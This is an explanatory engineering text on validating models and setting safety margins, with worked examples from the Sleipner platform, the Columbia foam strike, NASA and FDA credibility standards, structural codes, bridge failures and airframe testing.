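Some concrete specialists have since argued that a *size effect* also reduced the wall's shear strength. A deep concrete beam without stirrups fails at a lower shear stress than a shallow one of the same shape, so a rule based on small laboratory beams can overestimate the strength of a large structure. *Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members Without Transverse Reinforcement*, which simulates beams from 1 to 4 m deep, finds that the stress at failure falls steadily with depth. *Critique of Critical Shear Crack Theory (CSCT) for fib Model Code Articles* (2018) reports that a correction for the effect would enter the American concrete code in 2019. The tricell wall was only about half a metre thick, so the effect there was probably smaller than in the simulated beams. It may explain part of the code's overestimate of the wall's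 strength, but the 65 m at which the wall failed already includes it.

### Why the checks missed the wall

The design software checked several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads, then listed the most critical places for engineers to examine by hand. It underestimated the force at the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it left them off the list. The hand checks were supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but the engineers relied on its list to decide where to check.

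The formal quality assurance was expensive and did not find the errors either. Wackers reports that Statoil wanted its own staff to spend fewer hours on reviews than on earlier platforms. Statoil hired an outside consultancy, Veritec, but only to check the documents that Statoil selected. When Veritec expressed concern about irregular elements in the model, Norwegian Contractors asked two consultants to review them, and the team corrected some but left those in the tricells. Those elements were 13 and 26 degrees away from square, and a handbook for the software reported good results up to 45 degrees. The team also knew that engineers had used and approved similar elements on an earlier platform. These were reasons to trust the mesh in general, but the shear in this particular wall still needed to be checked.

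Other decisions removed chances to limit the damage or notice the problem. The engineers rejected a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every height, whatever the calculations showed. They did so because the steel would add cost and weight, the thin walls had little room for it, and they trusted the calculations. To save work, they also drew one tricell with every type of bar and gave the number of bars at each height in a separate list. That number could be zero, so the drawing could show stirrups where the wall had none.

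Wackers concludes that there was "no error" in the original work, because no firm rule prohibited skewed elements and each choice seemed reasonable to competent people at the time. This explains well why nobody noticed, but the calculated shear was still too low by nearly half. Multiplying the pressure by half the span would have revealed the error, and NAFEMS says the engineers apparently did not do this. The estimate alone might not have saved the wall, which would still have passed the code's rule. But an estimate twice the computer's figure would have given the engineers a strong reason to examine the wall.

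The same error turned up in the base of Draugen, a platform that Norwegian Contractors was building for Shell. Shell stopped work on the base and ordered independent analyses, which took about three months and agreed with the builder's model tests. Shell's manager for the base recalled that, from then on, Shell had independent experts test all the important conclusions.

### The replacement

Statoil had promised customers gas from 1 October 1993, and Collins and colleagues estimate that lost production might have cost $1 million a day. Correcting the software would have taken too long, so the engineers went back to the hand methods they had used for the first Condeeps some 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results were available, they had designed the whole base by hand and built most of it.

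The replacement kept the basic design but had thicker walls and better steel in the tricell corners. The engineers ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading. Barry reports that the new tricell joints were 70% stronger in tests, which would raise the failure point from 65 m to about 110 m, just above the 105 m needed. On 29 April 1993 the builders joined the new base to its deck.

The engineers designed a sound second base using hand calculations, but this does not show how well the method would have worked for the first. When they designed the second, they knew which part had failed, and they could use test results as well as calculations to check whether the new part was strong enough.

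## Comparing the model with measurement and rating its credibility

The designers of Sleipner's second base had test results to compare with their calculations. Several standards now describe how to compare a model with measurements and how to tell decision-makers how far they can trust it.

### Setting a prediction against a measurement

The analyst first chooses the quantity the decision depends on. For the shelf bracket, this is the sag of the tip, because the requirement limits it to 3 mm. Someone then measures the sag in an experiment that was not used to build or adjust the model. The rigid-wall model predicted 2.5 mm and the real bracket sagged 4.0 mm, so the prediction was 1.5 mm too low.

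Wrong equations need not be the only cause of such a difference. The calculation has some numerical error, the inputs (such as the thickness of the steel) are never exact, and neither is the measurement. ASME's V&V 20, a validation standard for models of fluid flow and heat transfer, combines the three uncertainties like this:

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_meas²)

Each u is a standard uncertainty, which is roughly the typical size of that error. The formula adds squares because independent errors partly cancel. For the bracket, the figures might be:

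- numerical error: 0.02 mm, from a refinement study
- inputs: 0.11 mm, mainly because the sag is very sensitive to the thickness of the arm
- measurement: 0.10 mm
- combined: √(0.0004 + 0.0121 + 0.0100) = 0.15 mm

The error due to the equations probably lies within two combined uncertainties of the observed difference, so the model predicts 1.2 to 1.8 mm too little sag. This is enough to change the decision, because the predicted sag meets the 3 mm requirement but the measured sag does not.

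The analyst might replace the rigid wall with a spring and choose the spring's stiffness so that the model gives exactly 4.0 mm. This is *calibration*, and the agreement it produces is not evidence that the model is right, but a new experiment could provide some. Suppose the workshop fits an arm 300 mm long and loads its tip with 100 newtons. The adjusted model predicts a sag of 5.9 mm, and the measured sag is 6.1 mm. The combined uncertainty is 0.27 mm, larger than before partly because the spring's stiffness is uncertain. The difference of 0.2 mm is within the uncertainty, so the test reveals no error in the equations, though they could still be wrong by up to about 0.7 mm.

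A poor experiment makes it easier for a model to pass. With a measurement uncertainty of 1 mm, the rigid-wall model's error of 1.5 mm would have been within two combined uncertainties. It therefore helps to decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable. NASA requires projects to define what counts as a "favorable comparison". At a minimum, the uncertainty ranges around the predicted and measured averages must overlap.

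NASA defines a *validation point* as a set of conditions in which the model compares favourably with measurement, and the *domain of validation* as the region that encloses all these points. This domain limits the use of a model much as the operating envelope limits the use of a design.

### The foam that struck Columbia

NASA's rules for models grew out of an accident in which engineers used a model far outside its domain. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after lift-off. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

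While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with an equation called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces it to a 1966 formula for the impact of tiny meteoroids. Crater gives the depth p to which an object penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

L, d and ρ are the object's length, diameter and density. V is its speed into the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density.

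Engineers had tested the Crater equation with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. The estimate for the Columbia foam was 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), or 400 times the largest volume tested. The larger of two early estimates was 640 times that volume. The foam's speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were within the equation's limits, but its diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2. For objects of the same shape, the depth Crater predicts is proportional to their length. An object with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as long, so Crater predicts a hole about 7.4 times as deep. Engineers had not tested whether this held for anything so large.

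Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this prediction because the equation left out a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile and had overestimated the damage in tests. But those tests had used small projectiles, so they could not show that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a large one.

The engineers reasoned in a similar way about the wing's carbon-composite leading edge. A related formula, calibrated with ice in 1984, predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. On one of its possible paths, the foam would hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. They judged that it would not penetrate at that angle because foam is less dense than ice. After the accident, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a leading-edge panel at 237 metres per second. It made a 400 by 400 mm hole, according to Warwick, writing for the aviation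 news site FlightGlobal.

The Board found that nobody had fully presented the assumptions behind the analysis, or their uncertainties, to the mission's managers. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam.

### How NASA rates a model

NASA began work on a standard for models in 2005 and issued the permanent version in 2008. Zang (2010), in *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, recalls that only five of the agency's ten centres agreed to its adoption. The others objected mainly that its scope was unclear, that it required too much documentation, that it should offer guidance instead of requirements, and that it should not include a rating scale. The chief engineer insisted on the scale. Lockheed Martin, a NASA contractor, estimated that compliance would add 1% to the cost of its modelling projects, but the company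 already had mature procedures. The standard is still compulsory only where a NASA programme or office specifies it.

Under the 2024 edition, a project first rates how critical the model is, based on the harm a wrong decision could cause and the model's influence on that decision. Influence is "controlling" if there is no other information, and "negligible" if there are ample tests of the real system in its real environment. A company that wanted to replace a structural test of an aircraft with a simulation would therefore be near the top of the scale. In the table, "full" marks the clear candidates for following the whole standard, and a dash means there is no pressing need to do so. "Optional" means that managers and NASA's technical authority decide together.

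| Influence of the model | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | – | Optional | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | – | Optional | Optional | Full | Full |
| Moderate | – | Optional | Optional | Optional | Full |
| Minor | – | – | – | Optional | Optional |
| Negligible | – | – | – | – | Optional |

The project then makes two assessments, which earlier editions combined. The *capability assessment* covers the model itself and takes place before its release. The *results assessment* covers a particular use of the model. Assessors rate several factors in each assessment from 0 to 4. The first three factors in the next table belong to the capability assessment and the last two to the results assessment. Robustness here means how well the analysts know which inputs the answer is sensitive to.

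| Level | Data | Verification | Validation | Uncertainty | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All traceable to the real system and accurate enough | All errors within the project's limits, by reliable methods | All outputs agree with the real system in its operating environment, over its full range | Statistical analysis of all outputs, covering every known source | Effects of over 50% of inputs, and many combinations |
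| 3 | All traceable to a sufficiently similar source; significant data accurate enough | All important errors within limits, by rigorous methods | All important outputs agree with the real system in a representative environment | Figures for most outputs, covering every known source | Effects of 20–50% of inputs, and some combinations |
| 2 | Most traceable to formal documents, with estimated uncertainties | Most important errors within limits, by documented methods | Some important outputs agree with a representative system | Figures for most sources, with a simplified estimate of their effect | Effects of under 20% of inputs |
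| 1 | Some traceable to informal documents | Informal checks | Sound concept, without comparison with measurements | Description of the sources in words | Estimates from similar problems |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

A model that meets only part of a level's definition gets the level below. NASA advises against combining the ratings into one score because a single score could hide a weak factor behind strong ones.

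Crater shows why the two assessments are separate. Its tests with small projectiles might have given it a respectable capability rating. But the results assessment includes a factor for how well the use fits the model, and level 2 requires the use to lie within the model's limits. The foam's diameter was three times the limit, so Crater could not have scored more than 1 on this factor.

### What the current handbook adds on AI models

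In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) applies the same assessments to AI models that predict how a real system will behave. It considers the standard less applicable to chatbots and other tools that only support the work.

Many of these AI models are *surrogates*, fast approximations trained on the results of a slower simulation. A surrogate has the simulation's limitations as well as its own. A surrogate trained on the rigid-wall bracket model might reproduce the predicted sag of 2.5 mm perfectly and still be wrong about the real bracket. Under the 2024 standard, a more detailed model can replace measurements in validation only if it meets the conditions for the same level itself.

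The handbook calls for validation data that are independent of the training data. It also suggests four questions about the training data:

- Are there enough data to fit every parameter of the model with the necessary confidence?
- Do the data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones?
- Do they contain coincidental patterns that the model could mistake for real ones?
- Are they so clean that the model will be unable to handle noisy inputs from the real system?

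The analyst should also show that the neural network suits the problem, since one that is too simple cannot match the real system's behaviour and one that is too complex may fit coincidences in the data. Outsiders often cannot make these checks because developers usually keep the training data private, even when they publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). NASA warns that this may make evaluation "difficult or impossible".

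### From question to evidence for a medical device

ASME's V&V 40 standard of 2018 adapts several of NASA's ideas to medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), its guidance for manufacturers who use physics-based models to support an application. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained the guidance in a webinar of the same title. It has nine steps:

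1. State the *question of interest*, which must concern the real device and be narrower than "Is the device safe?"
2. Define the *context of use*: what the model calculates, and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the *model risk*, which depends on the model's influence on the decision and the harm a wrong decision could cause.
4. Choose the evidence to collect.
5. Set credibility goals for that evidence, in proportion to the risk.
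6. Explain why the planned evidence would be adequate if it turns out as expected. The FDA recommends that manufacturers show it the plan at this stage.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the actual evidence is adequate.
9. Write a report.

The guidance lists eight types of evidence, including code verification, bench tests, measurements in living subjects and comparisons with population data. Calibration results also count, but the manufacturer must label them as such. The list is wider than in V&V 40, which tacitly assumes that manufacturers can validate a model with new, well-controlled bench tests. This is often impossible inside the body. FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* reports that good human data are scarce and that nobody has rigorously evaluated many established models.

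Take a stent, a small metal mesh tube that holds an artery open. Each heartbeat flexes it, so over ten years it must survive nearly 400 million cycles without cracking. Suppose a manufacturer makes six sizes and has a finite-element model that predicts the greatest repeated strain, or relative stretch, in each. The question of interest is whether the stents will resist fatigue under the worst loads likely in the artery. A fractured stent could seriously injure a patient, so the possible harm is high throughout, but the model's influence depends on what the manufacturer tests:

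| Context of use | Model risk | Stents in the validation test | Acceptable numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fatigue-tests all six sizes, and uses the model only to decide which to test first | Low | One | 10% |
| It tests only the size that the model ranks as the worst | Medium | Several, but too few for statistics | 5% |
| It tests none of the finished stents, and relies on the model and fatigue data for the metal | High | Enough for statistics | 2% |

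The three grades for the number of stents come from Pathmanathan's example of a credibility goal. The percentages are only illustrative, because the FDA does not prescribe a level of credibility. The manufacturer has to choose and justify its goals.

Adequacy also depends on how close the prediction is to the limit, so a model with the same validation results can be adequate for one stent but not for another. Suppose the metal survives repeated strains of 0.40% and the model predicts 0.25% in the stent, a safety factor of 1.6. If validation shows that the true strain could be a quarter higher than predicted, it could reach 0.31%, which is still safe. In another stent with a predicted strain of 0.36%, the same error would mean that the true strain could reach 0.45% and the stent could break.

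### AI models in drug decisions

The 2023 guidance does not cover standalone AI models. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a similar procedure for those that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It also begins with the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. The developer then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and judges whether they are adequate.

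As with the stent, model risk depends on how the model is used. Suppose an AI model predicts which people in a drug trial are unlikely to have a dangerous reaction. The risk is much higher if doctors send those people home without monitoring than if everyone stays in hospital and the doctors use the model only to decide whom to visit first.

A model that learned from data may have no physical equations to check, so the evidence has to be different. The law firm Sterne Kessler lists the problems that the FDA's procedure is meant to address: biased datasets, opaque models, accuracy that is hard to verify, and performance that drifts over time. Because of drift, an AI model that was adequate when the FDA accepted its results may not stay adequate.

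The document was still a draft in July 2026, and even final FDA guidance of this kind normally does not bind companies. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency also released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs, which FDA (2026) describes as a foundation for developing good practice.

### Rating the process instead of the accuracy

Szabó, whose company sells simulation software, objects that the ASME and NASA standards rate whether analysts carried out the proper activities, when a decision-maker needs to know how large the error in a particular prediction could be. For example, a spacecraft's designers may need to know every margin of safety to within 3%. They cannot tell from a validation rating of 3 whether they have that accuracy, and a model can comply fully with the standards even if nobody has calculated how large its errors could be.

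NASA replies that the scale was never meant to supply this number. Zang quotes the original standard, which states that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility" but assesses the results, and the rigour of the work behind them, against factors that affect how people judge credibility. Analysts had to report the uncertainty of their results separately, but the original standard also allowed them to state that they had no estimate, so Szabó's objection had some merit. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory likewise preferred to review numerical results instead of ratings.

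An error estimate holds only for conditions like those in which the error was measured. An estimate from Crater's tests with small projectiles would have been misleading for the Columbia foam, and asking whether the model was being used within its limits would have exposed the problem. Szabó accepts this point, and calls predictions reliable only if the inputs lie within the range for which the model has been calibrated. A decision-maker therefore needs both the error estimate and an assessment of whether the model suits the intended use. It would also be useful to compare old ratings with later measurements, to find out whether models with higher ratings make smaller errors.

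### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz raised a more fundamental objection in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, because such systems are open, meaning that some influences on them are always unknown or poorly measured. When a prediction fails, it may be unclear which assumption was wrong. Even a correct prediction may result from two errors that cancelled, and a different model might have predicted the same result. In their view, successful predictions can support a model but never prove it, and calling the model "validated" misleads the public. They were particularly concerned about models that inform public decisions, such as where to bury nuclear waste.

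The bracket has the same problem on a small scale. The analyst matched the measured sag of 4.0 mm by adding a spring at the wall. Keeping the wall rigid and reducing the stiffness of the steel from 200,000 to 125,000 newtons per square millimetre would have matched it equally well, but for the wrong reason. The test with the longer arm distinguishes the two explanations. The model with the softer steel predicts a sag of 6.75 mm and the one with the spring predicts 5.9 mm. The measured sag is 6.1 mm, which is closer to the spring model's prediction. A third model might still fit both tests.

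The standards largely accept the logical point. NASA's handbook describes models as "necessarily imperfect", and for both NASA and ASME, validation concerns only a model's intended uses. Saying that a model is valid for those uses is a weaker claim than the one Oreskes and colleagues attacked. A model can be false in many respects and still predict a bracket's sag closely enough for someone to decide whether to sell the bracket.

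The weaker claim still depends on measurements taken under conditions close to the intended use. Engineers can usually get these for a bracket or a stent, because they can build several copies, load them as they choose and repeat the test. Nobody can observe a nuclear-waste site for 10,000 years before deciding whether to build it, so its designers have to extrapolate far beyond their measurements, as the engineers did with Crater.

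## Safety factors and structural codes

Even a model that agrees with measurement leaves some uncertainty, because steel beams vary in strength and nobody knows how much snow will fall on a roof in the next 50 years. Engineers allow for this by making structures stronger than the expected loads require. *Structural codes*, the rulebooks for buildings and bridges, specify how much stronger. *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history from the US standards agency NIST, explains that civil engineers depend heavily on these codes because most of their projects are too large and too individual to test, so they have to rely on calculation.

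### From one safety factor to several

Until the 1960s, American codes used a single safety factor. An engineer might have to keep the calculated stress below 60% of the yield stress, at which steel starts to bend permanently. This is a safety factor of 1.67. Committees chose such numbers by judgement, and nobody knew what risk of failure they implied. Over the century the factors generally fell. Taras (2021) dates a factor of about 3 for steel to around 1930 and one of 1.5 to 1.7 to around 1970. The fall was smaller than it looks, because the earlier factor applied to the stress at which steel breaks and the later one to the yield stress, which is lower.

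Modern codes put separate factors on loads and strengths. For a roof beam, the procedure under the Eurocodes, the European structural codes, is roughly this:

1. *Find the characteristic loads.* Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, gives the usual definitions. For the roof's own weight, which builders can predict well, engineers take the average. For snow, they take a load that has only a 2% chance of occurring or being surpassed in any one year. Suppose these are 20 and 30 kilonewtons.
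2. *Multiply each load by its factor.* The factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones, which gives 27 + 45 = 72 kilonewtons.
3. *Find the characteristic strength.* This is a low value that 95% of such beams would surpass, say 80 kilonewtons.
4. *Divide it by a strength factor.* With a factor of 1.1, the result is 72.7 kilonewtons. This is more than 72, so the beam passes.

Several variable loads seldom peak together, so codes also specify *load combinations*. In 1980 the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, proposed the set below for American buildings. D is the structure's own weight, L the load from people and furniture, S snow, W wind and E earthquake. A structure has to pass every line:

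- 1.4 D
- 1.2 D + 1.6 L
- 1.2 D + 1.6 S + (0.5 L or 0.8 W)
- 1.2 D + 1.3 W + 0.5 L
- 1.2 D + 1.5 E + (0.5 L or 0.2 S)
- 0.9 D − (1.3 W or 1.5 E)

The last line is for structures held down by their own weight, where a single safety factor can be badly misleading. In the Bureau's example, a structure's weight compresses its base by 400 pounds per square inch, and the wind pulls one side upwards with 500. The net pull is 100 and the material can bear 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, to 600, the net pull reaches 200 and the material fails. The combination 0.9 D − 1.3 W gives a net pull of 650 − 360 = 290, which exceeds 200, so the design would not pass. The Bureau notes that engineers had attributed the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this cause.

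### The reliability index

Engineers compare designs with the *reliability index*, which is the distance between average strength and average load, measured in standard deviations of their difference. Suppose a part has an average strength of 70, with a standard deviation of 6, and the load on it averages 40, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two are independent and both follow the normal bell curve, then

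index = (70 − 40) ÷ √(6² + 5²) = 30 ÷ 7.81 = 3.84

This corresponds to about 6 failures in 100,000.

Now suppose that the analysis behind the figure of 40 was wrong, and that the true load is larger, with its scatter larger in the same proportion. The part is unchanged, but its chance of failure is not:

| Share of the true load that the analysis found | True average load | Reliability index | Chance of failure |
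|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 3.84 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 90% | 44.4 | 3.1 | 9 in 10,000 |
| 75% | 53.3 | 1.9 | 3 in 100 |
| 53% | 75.5 | −0.5 | 69 in 100 |

The last row has the same error as the shear force in Sleipner's tricell wall. The margin is enough for ordinary scatter and for a modest error in the model, though such an error makes the structure less safe. It is not enough for a gross mistake. *The Second Generation Eurocodes* (Formichi, 2025) quotes a note in the new European rules that they make no allowance for "gross human errors". JCSS's *Target Reliability*, from an international committee on structural safety, likewise excludes failures due to human error or ignorance from its recommended values. The actual failure rate is therefore probably higher than the index suggests.

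The index can also be used to compare separate safety factors with a single one. Köhler's example is a beam that carries its own weight and one variable load at mid-span. The variable load, which is harder to predict than the weight, dominates in short beams, and the weight dominates in long ones. Köhler fits a single safety factor to a range of spans, then fits three separate factors to the same range. On Köhler's figures, a 3 m beam designed with the single factor would be over 100 times as likely to fail in a given year as a 20 m beam. With the separate factors, it would be less than three times as likely.

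### Calibration to structures that had served well

JCSS recommends how high the index should be by weighing the cost of extra safety against the consequences of failure. Its targets for a one-year period range from 3.1, where failure would do little harm and extra safety is expensive, to 4.7, where failure would be serious and extra safety is cheap.

The National Bureau of Standards started from existing practice instead. Its team calculated the index for many typical beams, columns and other members that met the codes of 1979. The average was about 3.0 for members carrying their own weight plus people or snow, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. The team then chose load factors that reproduced those values. *Calibration* here means adjusting the rule until it gives designs about as safe as those engineers already trusted, rather than adjusting a model to fit a measurement.

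The lower values for wind and earthquakes were hard to interpret. They might mean that the usual calculations overestimated those loads, so that buildings were safer than they appeared, or that engineers had unknowingly been accepting more risk. The team kept the values and left the question to a wider debate.

The Eurocodes have a central target of 3.8 over 50 years, or about 7 failures in 100,000. According to a 2024 background report that Formichi quotes, the factors of 1.35 and 1.50 meet this target on average. When researchers optimised the factors mathematically, according to the same report, the factor for permanent loads fell to 1.20, but the one for snow rose to 2.35. The roof beam above would then have to carry 94.5 kilonewtons instead of 72. The report advises caution about such a large increase because the theory is open to question, the cost could be large, and existing structures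 have not performed badly enough to require it.

The second-generation Eurocodes keep the two load factors but make robustness an explicit requirement, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause disproportionate damage. They also add a consequence class below the existing three and another above them, an annex with guidance on checking designs and limiting gross errors, and a separate part on existing structures. In the UK, the first generation remains available until 30 March 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards*. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) acknowledges that the argument about targets and load factors continues.

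American engineers recently found that their snow rule gave uneven levels of safety from place to place. Its load factor of 1.6 came from averaging snow behaviour at eight places. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* describes how researchers used 40 more years of data, from nearly 8,000 places, to calculate a separate load for each site. The target is a reliability index of 3.0, or an annual failure probability of about 3 in 100,000. In Baltimore, the design load for snow on the ground, including safety factors, rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot. Snow there usually melts between storms, so the worst winter can bring a far heavier load than a typical one. In cities such as Minneapolis, where heavy snow is routine, the design load may fall.

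### Tacoma Narrows

Every factor in a code multiplies a load or strength that engineers already know to calculate. If a design goes beyond past experience, an effect that nobody calculates may determine whether it fails.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened and collapsed in 1940. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* compares it with the George Washington Bridge of 1931. Tacoma's span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than double the George Washington's ratio. Tacoma's deck weighed under 9 tonnes per metre, against 46 for the George Washington's. Designers of the time treated wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge was strong enough for that. But its light, narrow deck could also twist, and the twisting changed the wind's force in a way that made the deck twist more. A wind of 42 miles an hour destroyed the bridge. The investigators concluded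 that the design had followed accepted practice.

Engineers had once known about this danger. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges since 1818, and in the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, used stiffening trusses and extra cables to steady his decks. These worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about the problem and gradually left them out to make bridges more slender. Designers also had recent warnings, because wind had already set several new suspension bridges moving, one of them almost violently enough to cause damage. The replacement bridge at Tacoma had stiffening trusses.

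### A bridge failure every 30 years?

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker studied 143 structural accidents and identified a series of major bridge failures: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and several steel box-girder bridges around 1970. They argued that in each type of bridge, a factor that had little effect on the early, smaller examples became decisive as designers extended the design. By then designers had forgotten the limits of their methods. They also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, which might be how long it takes one generation of engineers to replace another.

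The explanation fits some of these bridges better than others. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian who popularised it, reviews them in American Scientist (2004). The explanation fits the Dee Bridge well, since it was the longest of its type and the government inspector virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges had apparently succeeded. It fits the Tay Bridge poorly, since none of that bridge's spans was unusually long, its designer had assumed perhaps a fifth of the possible wind force, and the head of the inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained.

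The evidence for the 30-year interval is much weaker. Sibly and Walker chose five dates in hindsight from a large number of accidents, and they offered the pattern as a point for discussion. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reports that Petroski later used it to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to towers, would fail catastrophically around 2000. None did. The cables of several had started to vibrate, but engineers fitted dampers.

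Petroski then counted two footbridges instead, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. Both closed within days of opening, in 1999 and 2000, because they swayed sideways under pedestrians, but neither collapsed. Discover suggests that the missing failure was the Minneapolis bridge collapse of 2007, seven years late, but Petroski excludes it because undersized steel plates caused it. The forecast is hard to refute if supporters can change the type of bridge, the meaning of "failure" or the date afterwards. Petroski's forecast can next be tested around 2030.

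The footbridges are better evidence for the explanation than for the interval. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, an effect that designers had always been able to ignore. On these long, light bridges, the pushes came at close to the deck's natural frequency. Once the deck moved, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more. Engineers in Paris had 150 people dance on the bridge there before it opened, but they did not find the problem.

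### Fifty-six years to change a shear rule

Code committees can also be slow to act on a danger that researchers have already measured. The American rule for shear in concrete beams and slabs without stirrups dates from 1963. It was based on a large set of tests, but the specimens averaged only 340 mm deep. Deeper concrete is weaker in shear, and *Shear behaviour of thick slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) explains this size effect. The rough faces of a crack grip each other and transfer part of the shear force, but thicker slabs have wider cracks, which weaken the grip.

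To measure the effect, the researchers built a strip of slab 4 m deep and loaded it until it broke:

| | Load at failure (kilonewtons) |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the 2014 American code | 2,615 |
| Predicted by the 2014 Canadian code | 675 |
| Measured | 685 |
| Predicted by the 2019 American code | 394 |

The 2014 American rule, essentially unchanged since 1963, predicted almost four times the true strength. Many experts did little better. Half of the 66 entries in a competition held before the test overestimated the strength by a factor of 1.5 to 5.5.

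G. N. J. Kani had published a paper in 1967 asking how safe large concrete beams were. The American provisions were still in force in 2000, three years after Selby and colleagues had criticised them. Northwestern University's *Bažant’s Size Effect Law Adopted for ACI Design Code* recounts that Zdeněk Bažant, a professor there, argued for a correction for 35 years before the American Concrete Institute adopted one in 2019. The new rule multiplies the shear strength by

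√(2 ÷ (1 + d/254)), but never by more than 1,

where d is the depth in millimetres. The factor is 1 at a depth of 254 mm and about 0.35 for the 4 m strip.

The Canadian code already allowed for size, so lack of knowledge does not explain the whole delay. Large tests are expensive, and only 4% of shear tests have used specimens deeper than a metre. Very thick slabs were also less common in the past, so engineers had little warning from slabs in service. Moehle (2019) links the rule change to the growing use of such slabs in large buildings. Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update* reports that the new rule cuts the calculated shear strength by roughly 30 to 40%, and that makers of precast concrete have complained. For the 4 m strip, the new rule errs on the safe side by over 40%.

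### What margin costs

Extra strength can add little to the cost of an ordinary building. STRUCTURE magazine describes a cost comparison for metal buildings in Baltimore, where the new snow rule raised the total design load on the roof by 30%. The buildings cost only about 1% more, because most of a building's price does not depend on the strength of its roof.

It is much harder to increase a structure's safety factor when its own weight is a large part of its load. If a steel rod 2,000 m long hangs from its top end, its own weight causes a stress of about 154 newtons per square millimetre at the top, however thick the rod is. If a weight on the lower end adds another 46, the total is 200. Mild steel yields at about 250, so the safety factor is 1.25. Doubling the rod's cross-section halves only the stress from the added weight, so the factor rises to only 1.41. For a rod 10 m long with the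 same total stress, doubling the cross-section would almost double the factor.

Every tonne of structure in a ship or aircraft takes the place of cargo or fuel, a problem similar to Sleipner's. For this reason, aircraft structures generally have a safety factor of only 1.5.

Engineers can reduce the safety margin without lowering the reliability index if they also reduce the scatter in strength and load. In the earlier example, the average strength was 70 and the average load 40. If a lighter design lowers the strength to 60, the index drops from 3.84 to 2.56. Cutting both standard deviations by a third, through more uniform materials and better control of the loads, restores it to 3.84. But the lighter design is less tolerant of mistakes in the analysis. If the calculated load is again only 90% of the true load, the chance of failure is about 2 in 1,000, more than double that of the stronger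 part.

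## Testing the physical structure

Civil engineers can rarely break a full-size bridge to find out whether their safety factors were adequate. But an aircraft manufacturer that plans to sell hundreds of nearly identical airliners can afford to break one, and the usual safety factor of 1.5 sets the target load for the test.

### From small samples to a whole airframe

Engineers arrange the tests in a pyramid. They start at the bottom with small samples of material, which they pull, bend and squash until they break. They then test details such as joints, followed by panels, a wing or a section of fuselage, and finally the whole airframe. For the 787, Boeing's *787 Quality Information* reports more than 100,000 smaller tests in addition to those on the full-size structure. Small tests are cheap enough to repeat, so engineers can measure how much strength varies from one sample to the next. Large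 tests show how load travels between parts, but engineers usually have only one specimen.

A laboratory cannot easily keep a whole wing hot and damp for years. Airbus UK's *Large Scale Composite Testing at Airbus Filton Site* (2004) describes the usual substitute, which is to test a dry wing at a higher load. For example, if small samples lose 10% of their strength in hot, damp conditions, engineers can multiply the normal test load by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11.

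*Limit load* is the highest load that engineers expect the aircraft to meet in service, and *ultimate load* is 1.5 times that. The European rules require the structure to bear limit load without harmful permanent bending and ultimate load without failing, according to *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* (2012), a discussion on a system-safety mailing list. With the flaps retracted, the limit load for an upward manoeuvre is 2.5 g, so the wings must carry 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. The ultimate load is 3.75 g. Normal flight seldom involves more than about 1.3 g.

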